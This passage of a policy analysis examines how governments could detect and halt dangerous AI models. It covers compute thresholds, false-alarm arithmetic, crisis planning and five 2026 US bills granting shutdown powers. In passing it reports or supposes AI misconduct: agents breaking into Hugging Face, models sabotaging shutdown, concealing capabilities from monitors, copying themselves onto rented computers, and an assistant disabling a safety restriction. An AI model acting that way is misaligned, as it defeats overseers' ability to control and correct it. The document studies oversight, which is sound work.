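| 18 months | About 23 times the threshold | About 226 hours |
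| 24 months | 64 times the threshold | 640 hours |

Transformer suggested that a legislature might need two years to write new rules after dangerous capabilities appeared. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, measured capability would reach 32 times the threshold after even an 18-month lag.

One response is to set the threshold lower. If the order must take effect by the time models can do 40-hour tasks, a six-month lag requires a threshold of about 14 hours, and an 18-month lag requires one below two hours. But a lower threshold would cover many harmless models. The calculation also assumes steady growth, and a task twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

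### Illustration: false alarms

Now suppose that 2 percent of models are dangerous. A test catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not dangerous | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, about 27 percent, are correct. The test is fairly accurate, but there are so many harmless models that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than true ones.

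Screening models by compute first would make the test's alarms much more reliable. If officials used compute to exclude small models, and 20 percent of the remaining models were dangerous, about 82 percent of the same test's alarms would be correct. This supports Weil and colleagues' recommendation that officials use compute to choose which models to examine and capability tests to decide what happens next. The filter would still miss any dangerous model trained with little compute.

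### Illustration: when to act

An alarm that is usually wrong may still justify action. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *F* the cost of a false trigger and *M* the cost of a missed one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is cheaper when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If an unnecessary halt costs $1 billion and a missed danger costs $99 billion, halting a model is justified once its probability of being dangerous exceeds 1 percent. A model flagged by the test above has a 27 percent chance of being dangerous, so officials should halt it. They should leave the cleared models alone, because only two in 933, or about 0.2 percent, are dangerous. Without the test, officials would know only that 2 percent of models are dangerous on average, which would justify halting all of them. In this example, the test is useful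 mainly because it clears more than 90 percent of the models.

The losses are hard to estimate. *F* should include lost trust in later warnings as well as lost business. The formula also assumes that acting prevents the harm completely. It still suggests that governments should respond to weak evidence with measures that would cause only small losses, such as further testing, because a smaller *F* lowers the probability at which acting is worthwhile.

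### Who may update a threshold

An outdated threshold may miss dangerous models that need less compute than before, or keep covering models that years of use have shown to be safe. Weil and colleagues believe that updating is perhaps the most important element of an AI law. They note that the only update provided for in the final draft of SB 1047 was an adjustment for inflation.

In the EU, the Commission can make such changes, and add benchmarks, by delegated act. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that this type of secondary legislation does not need a full parliamentary vote. Parliament or the member states' governments can still block it.

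In the United States, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would keep the decision about which models are covered in Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only after a joint resolution approving it became law. The bill was still in a Senate committee in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026).

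The bill also requires the Secretary to send Congress an annually updated plan for permanent oversight that accounts for improvements in efficiency. The threshold would stay fixed until Congress voted to change it. The programme would last seven years unless Congress renewed it. At the lowest estimate above, a threefold fall each year, the compute needed for a given ability would shrink by a factor of nearly 2,200 over that time.

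The case for a vote in Congress is that changing the threshold changes who must obey the law. Without one, an agency could extend a law about catastrophic risks to ordinary chatbots, or exempt favoured companies. But Congress has repeatedly let the Defense Production Act lapse, so it might easily neglect a technical adjustment. Agencies are not especially fast either. Khan notes that American agencies must normally publish a proposed change to a binding rule, take comments and explain their decision. She thinks these steps protect against undue influence by the companies, which know the technology best.

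Weil and colleagues suggest ways to limit an agency's discretion without requiring a vote on each change. The law can name a competent agency, give it data and expert staff, set dates for regular reviews and state the purpose of any change. A purpose clause might restrict the rule to the most advanced models or to those that substantially increase a particular risk. Congress could also set upper and lower limits, as it did when it let the President change a tariff by no more than 50 percent. This approach seems better suited to AI than a fixed number or unlimited discretion.

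Even frequent updates cannot keep a compute threshold useful forever. *The Closing Window* warns that if a single consumer graphics chip could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

### Planning by response capacity

Governments can also prepare without predicting when a dangerous capability will arrive. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should work out what they would need to do in many possible crises and build the abilities that are useful in most of them. Defence and disaster planners already use this approach.

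Planning for one expected danger has a poor record. Influenza topped Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations did not allow for a virus that spread without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. Experts disagree even more widely about AI, and disputes over whether it has crossed a threshold can delay action. Without settling those disputes, officials can still establish who would detect a model that copied itself onto rented computers tomorrow, which agency would take charge, and what legal power that agency would have to shut the computers down.

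Mengesha and colleagues wrote 28 scenarios covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They listed 65 things a government might have to do, each combining an action with a target, such as containing a model or cutting off its computing power. For each combination, they asked whether the action would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it.

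Mengesha and colleagues completed ratings for only 13 of the 65 abilities and judged that 12 of those would generally need advance preparation. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so lacking any one of them could make the response fail. Existing institutions were better placed to handle biological and cyber threats. Coordination between agencies and with other countries was useful under most of a government's possible priorities, so they recommend naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis now.

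These results are tentative, because the researchers rated the abilities themselves and nobody rated any of them more than twice. The method also depends on forecasts more than it first appears to, because the choice of scenarios affects which abilities look useful, and weighting the scenarios equally is itself a judgement about what to prepare for. A government that cannot afford all 65 abilities must still decide which dangers deserve the most money.

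The paper's case is strongest where laws already require companies to report incidents. A report achieves little unless the agency that receives it can verify the facts and contain the problem. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not determine when to act, so it cannot replace a trigger, but it could shorten the delay after a trigger is met. In the illustration above, cutting the lag from 18 months to six would mean acting at 2.8 times the threshold instead of 23 times.

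## Proposed powers to halt AI models

An agency that has traced a dangerous model to a company still needs legal authority to make the company switch it off. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had to rely on export-control law for that authority. By early December, there were five proposals in Washington to create a dedicated power, but none had become law. They differ on how much must go wrong before anyone can use the power, and on who decides.

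### How seldom anyone stops a harmful system

Perez surveyed 40 legal instruments and found few binding rules on stopping AI. He also had two language models from different laboratories independently classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, under a protocol fixed in advance. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system.

Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, he found that cases of informational, economic and societal harm mostly lacked legal authority or an institution to exercise it. Cases involving physical harm or agentic systems, which carry out tasks on their own using software tools, mostly lacked the technical ability to stop the system. A statute can grant authority in a day, but engineers have to build the technical controls before they are needed.

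The 80 percent figure probably overstates how rarely people intervene, because a system that someone switched off in time may never have been recorded as an incident. Two language models can also make the same mistake, even if different companies trained them. The finding about what was missing is even less certain because it depends on imagining a stop that never happened.

Authority and a working control may not be enough to ensure that someone stops a system. Perez describes an accident at a Massachusetts transit station in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which any of them was allowed to use, and he died ten days later.

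Existing AI laws focus on the means of stopping a system. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or a similar procedure, and a South Korean law provides for the emergency shutdown of intelligent information services. Such laws rarely specify who may stop a system, what counts as a safe state, or who is responsible if nobody acts in time. Perez proposes a duty to maintain the means of stopping an agentic system at every site where someone could halt it. He also proposes emergency powers over the infrastructure such systems run on, access to the evidence for authorities and independent evaluators, and fallback measures in case a stop fails.

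### Five proposals

Two of the five proposals are bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In the autumn, Anthropic gave members of Congress its own draft, the AEGIS Act.

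On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. By 4 December, they had turned it into a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff had proposed the MONITOR Act (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*, Transformer).

| Proposal | What must happen first | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
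| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed incident, outside testing | Secretary of Homeland Security | Introduced in July |
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent risk of catastrophe | Secretary of Commerce | Introduced in July, revised in November |
| AEGIS Act | An imminent risk of catastrophe from listed causes | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft |
| SAFE AI Act | For an emergency order, a serious and immediate danger. To block a release, an unacceptable one | Secretary of Commerce | Discussion draft |
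| MONITOR Act | Nothing, because every advanced model needs approval before release | Federal government | Newly proposed |

The Kill Switch Act responds to harm or loss of control that has already occurred. It covers models whose training would cost more than $100 million at cloud-computing prices, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue an order after determining that one of four kinds of incident has happened:

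- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down, or interference with it
- conduct by the model that its developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which means that the model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

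The second of these thresholds is met only after ten people have died or damage has reached $100 million. The others require no harm, which lets the government act early but also makes false triggers likely. For example, a programming assistant that turned off a safety restriction without permission to finish its task could count as a loss of control. The main safeguard is that any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

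According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version, the FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model helping someone develop or release a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". Like the laws in California and New York, the bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

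Anthropic's draft has a similar threshold. The danger must be foreseeable and imminent, threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, and come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model's escape from its developer's controls. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, drawing on a Politico report, reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt a model and could not halt one itself.

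None of these three would let officials halt a model simply because it had reached a given level of ability. The SAFE and MONITOR Acts come closer. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

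The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set limits. CAISI could require a specified level of human oversight as well, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A limit on growth would be based on capability alone, so it would depend heavily on the kind of measurements METR struggled to make at Anthropic.

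The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice of reviewing models before release. A licensing requirement is permanent, so it would not depend on detecting a trigger, but developers of harmless models would also have to wait for approval.

### Prospects in Congress

Supporters of the July bills had hoped to move faster. Obernolte wanted a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought Congress could combine it with other AI bills for a House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the Kill Switch Act that year (CNBC, 2026, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*). Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

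Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Fifty-six is four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills in the Senate, so an AI law would probably need some Republican support. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. Obernolte had not formally joined Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act by early December, though Trahan said they were still talking.

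One obstacle has been disagreement over whether a federal law should override state laws. The July FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's draft would do much the same. Trahan's revision of 19 November would preserve state laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Maloy supports the SAFE AI Act partly because it leaves states room to set their own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

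### What an order could do, and when it would end

The July texts of the Kill Switch and FRONTIER Acts set out their emergency powers in full. These powers differ most in how an order ends.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|
| Possible orders | Proportionate action, from suspending particular accounts to shutting the model down | Suspend or restrict all or part of a model's development, release or internal use |
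| Warning | None required | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too urgent |
| Review by officials | A petition to the same Secretary within 48 hours. The order stays in force meanwhile | A hearing, if the developer applies within 10 days. The department must decide within 30 days of the application |
| Review by a court | Federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order | Federal trial court in Washington, generally only after a final order |
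| End of the order | No date | 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one, which the Secretary can renew |
| Highest fine | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, with up to ten years in prison for wilful violations |

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary has five days to answer a developer's petition, and silence counts as a refusal. The bill sets no conditions for lifting an order. A developer that had fixed the fault would have no stated right to restart its model, and after 60 days it could no longer ask the appeals court to review the original order.

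Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before anyone has completed a technical assessment. A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing. A request made on that day would give the department until 10 April to decide. At the hearing, the department must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The restriction would end by 15 April unless the Secretary issued a final order. A final order issued on 10 April would last until 9 July, and each renewal of up to 90 days would need a new finding based on the facts at that time.

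Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and, where a remedy exists, what the developer could do. The Secretary would have to lift the order once those conditions are met or the imminent risk has gone, and respond within 14 days to a developer's request to lift it. Anthropic had none of these rights in June, when the Commerce Department restricted its models "until further notice". The Secretary would also have to send each order to Congress within three days and publish final orders, with redactions for security and trade secrets.

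The first stage is the weak point because no court could review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional claims. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, so a similar order could begin and end without any judge examining it. If the order were mistaken, the developer would still have lost those weeks of business.

The bill also tries to stop officials from using other laws for the same purpose. Any federal action that restricts a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk would have to follow this procedure or be unenforceable. This rule would probably not have settled the legality of the June letter. Lutnick based the letter on the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, so the government could argue that it addressed a different risk.

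### A dangerous test result before release

Suppose a large developer's own tests place a new model at the highest cyber level in the company's safety policy, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The company plans to release the model in two weeks. So far only employees have used the model, and nothing has gone wrong.

| Proposal | Who outside the company would learn of the result | Could the government stop the release? |
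|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody, unless the company chose to tell them | No |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department and an independent evaluator | Yes, if the risk is imminent |
| AEGIS Act | An independent evaluator, at its next review | Yes, if a judge agrees that the risk is imminent |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Yes, if the danger is unacceptable |
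| MONITOR Act | An independent evaluator | Yes, by withholding approval |

The Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or other structured testing. This makes sense, because developers would otherwise have a reason to avoid difficult tests, but it leaves the government without power to act until the model causes trouble outside testing. The company would then have 15 days to report the incident. Because of the exclusion, the Hugging Face incident, which began during a test, would not necessarily have triggered the bill it helped to prompt, as Anadolu Agency noted. The attack took place outside the test environment, so lawyers could argue for or against applying the exclusion.

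Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to report catastrophic risks from its models, including those it uses only internally. The biggest developers would also have to hire a licensed evaluator with access to unredacted records. The evaluator would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary after concluding that inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could follow the same day and could postpone the release, limit the model to approved users or require particular safeguards.

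The company could argue that no catastrophe is imminent while the model stays in its own systems, or that it will withhold the most dangerous abilities from the public. It could also point out that the bill counts help with a cyber weapon only if that help is not otherwise publicly available. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, when it showed that other models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. Under this bill, the argument would directly affect whether the government had the power to act.

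The evaluators might not be in place in time. The Commerce Department must first write licensing rules. After it licensed the first evaluator with room for a client, the biggest developers would have at least a year to hire one. Until then, the Secretary would depend mostly on what companies reported.

Anthropic's draft relies on a similar alert. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that evaluators under the draft would assess developers periodically and report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to prepare a case for the court. Judges can grant urgent orders within hours when the evidence is clear, but a disputed test result on an unreleased model would be hard to judge so quickly. The two-week gap before release might be long enough for a ruling, but delay could matter much more if users already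 had the model, as in June.

Under the SAFE AI Act, officials would see the result first-hand, without waiting for a company or its contractor to raise the alarm. Most of the Act's measures would not start for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. But the Secretary would have the emergency power almost immediately after the bill became law. Jacobs says this power is for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", which reopens the argument about whether an unreleased model qualifies.

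Under the MONITOR Act, a company would have to convince the government that its model was fit for release, and no official would need to prove an emergency. But approval before release does not by itself address risks that arise inside the company. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before one of the models involved had been released.

### Misuse and false assurance

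An official who can halt a model for safety reasons can also threaten to halt it for other reasons. Both the FRONTIER and SAFE Acts would give this power to the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee. The current secretary, Lutnick, has already used export controls to obtain commitments from Anthropic, and the Pentagon has threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against the company.

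Other countries also worry because an order from Washington can switch off a service their companies and hospitals use. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" on American technology. None of the proposals is known to give foreign users a way to contest an order.

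The best reply is that the government stopped a model in June without any such law. A statute that requires written reasons, a hearing and an expiry date could therefore restrain officials as well as empower them. This argument strongly supports the FRONTIER Act, which would require all three and limit the use of other powers. It gives much weaker support to the Kill Switch Act, which would leave existing powers in place and add one with no expiry date.

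Requiring a judge's approval, as Anthropic proposes, would protect better against political misuse. Anthropic would itself benefit from that protection, but an outside judge is still a sensible check on an official with reasons to favour or punish particular companies. Waiting for approval would slow the response, however. As a compromise, the Secretary could issue an order that would lapse very soon unless a judge confirmed it, so that the need for proof would not delay the first response.

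A halt power may also give false assurance. If a government has the authority to stop any dangerous model, people may assume that models still on sale are safe, when nobody has found a reason to stop them. Companies could encourage this assumption. The risk is greatest under the Kill Switch Act, which requires no outside testing before an incident. Regular independent assessments would reduce the risk, but only if the published versions made clear what the evaluators could not check. The FRONTIER Act requires evaluators to describe any limits on their access.

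### Thresholds that may be too high

Business Today pointed out that none of the recent AI incidents had caused mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage, the scale named in Anthropic's draft. The comparison is slightly misleading because the draft concerns the danger of such damage, whether or not it has happened. An attack that did little harm could still reveal a risk large enough to qualify.

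The word "imminent" may be a bigger obstacle. Suppose that halting a model for 90 days would cost $200 million whether or not an attack was coming, and would reliably prevent an attack that would cost $1 billion. The halt would be worthwhile once the probability of an attack exceeded 200 ÷ 1,000, or 20 percent. A judge might well want a higher probability before calling an attack imminent.

A high threshold is still reasonable for a complete shutdown, since the order would deprive every user of a product based on a prediction. It becomes a problem if the law provides nothing between reports and a shutdown, because a danger below $1 billion can still justify further testing or restrictions on some users. The FRONTIER Act partly fills this gap by letting the new Under Secretary for AI Security require an extra assessment after an incident or a significant change in risk. But an order to restrict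 even one use of a model would require the same imminent catastrophe as an order to stop it altogether.

### Disruption to people who depend on a model

Shutting down a widely used model can cause harm. Perez notes that an unnecessary emergency stop can injure escalator riders. A hospital that uses a model to sort urgent cases, or a company that uses one to detect intrusions, could be worse off while the model is unavailable.

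The Kill Switch Act deals with this more fully than the FRONTIER Act's emergency section. In writing its rules, the Department of Homeland Security must consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. It must also consider requiring developers to be able to slow a model down, disable a single capability, or move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version. After an order, the developer must notify affected users where practicable and preserve the model's weights and operating records, one of the matters Perez found missing from existing laws.

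These precautions appear mainly in the duty to prepare. The clause on emergency orders requires the response to be proportionate to the incident but does not mention people who rely on the model. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary limit an order to certain users or uses but does not require a plan for the others. Under either bill, a company that could not separate dangerous uses from ordinary ones quickly enough might have to switch everything off, as Anthropic did in June.

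A shutdown can also miss some copies of a model. An order under the FRONTIER Act would apply to modified versions and, in general, to later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. It would probably not bind a stranger running a copy downloaded earlier, or reach a model that had copied itself onto rented computers without anyone's help. Perez would therefore extend emergency orders to the infrastructure on which AI systems run.

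### Levels, rehearsals and defaults

Nuclear plants have a written list of emergency conditions, each tied to a response. The July FRONTIER Act has the beginnings of such a list. If the Secretary has published methods for judging these risks, a final order must include an assessment that applies them. But the section on emergency orders does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, and a provisional order does not need the assessment. "Present or impending" risk could therefore remain a matter of opinion, much like the criteria for a WHO emergency.

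The bills also differ on how to update which models they cover. The Kill Switch Act would require the Department of Homeland Security to update its definitions every year. The July FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold, but Trahan's summary mentions no power to lower it. As developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute, the threshold is more likely to need lowering.

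Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act's emergency section requires anyone to rehearse a shutdown. The Kill Switch Act requires developers to maintain the technical ability to stop a model, and officials must check compliance after they issue an order. A fault in the controls might go unnoticed until someone needed them. The operators at Salem 1 could shut down their reactor by hand when the automatic breakers failed, because they were in the control room and knew how. Regular exercises would show whether a developer could find every running copy of a model and whether its customers' backup systems worked, and would cost far less than an unnecessary shutdown.

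The FRONTIER Act's renewals resemble the 90-day reviews in the American rule for failing banks, but the default is the opposite. A failing bank must close unless regulators act, whereas a restricted model returns to use unless the Secretary acts. This protects developers from restrictions that outlast their purpose, but an evaluator's warning can go unanswered. The Secretary "may" issue an order but never has to, and need not explain a decision to leave the model alone, which is the same freedom the NRC had at Davis-Besse.
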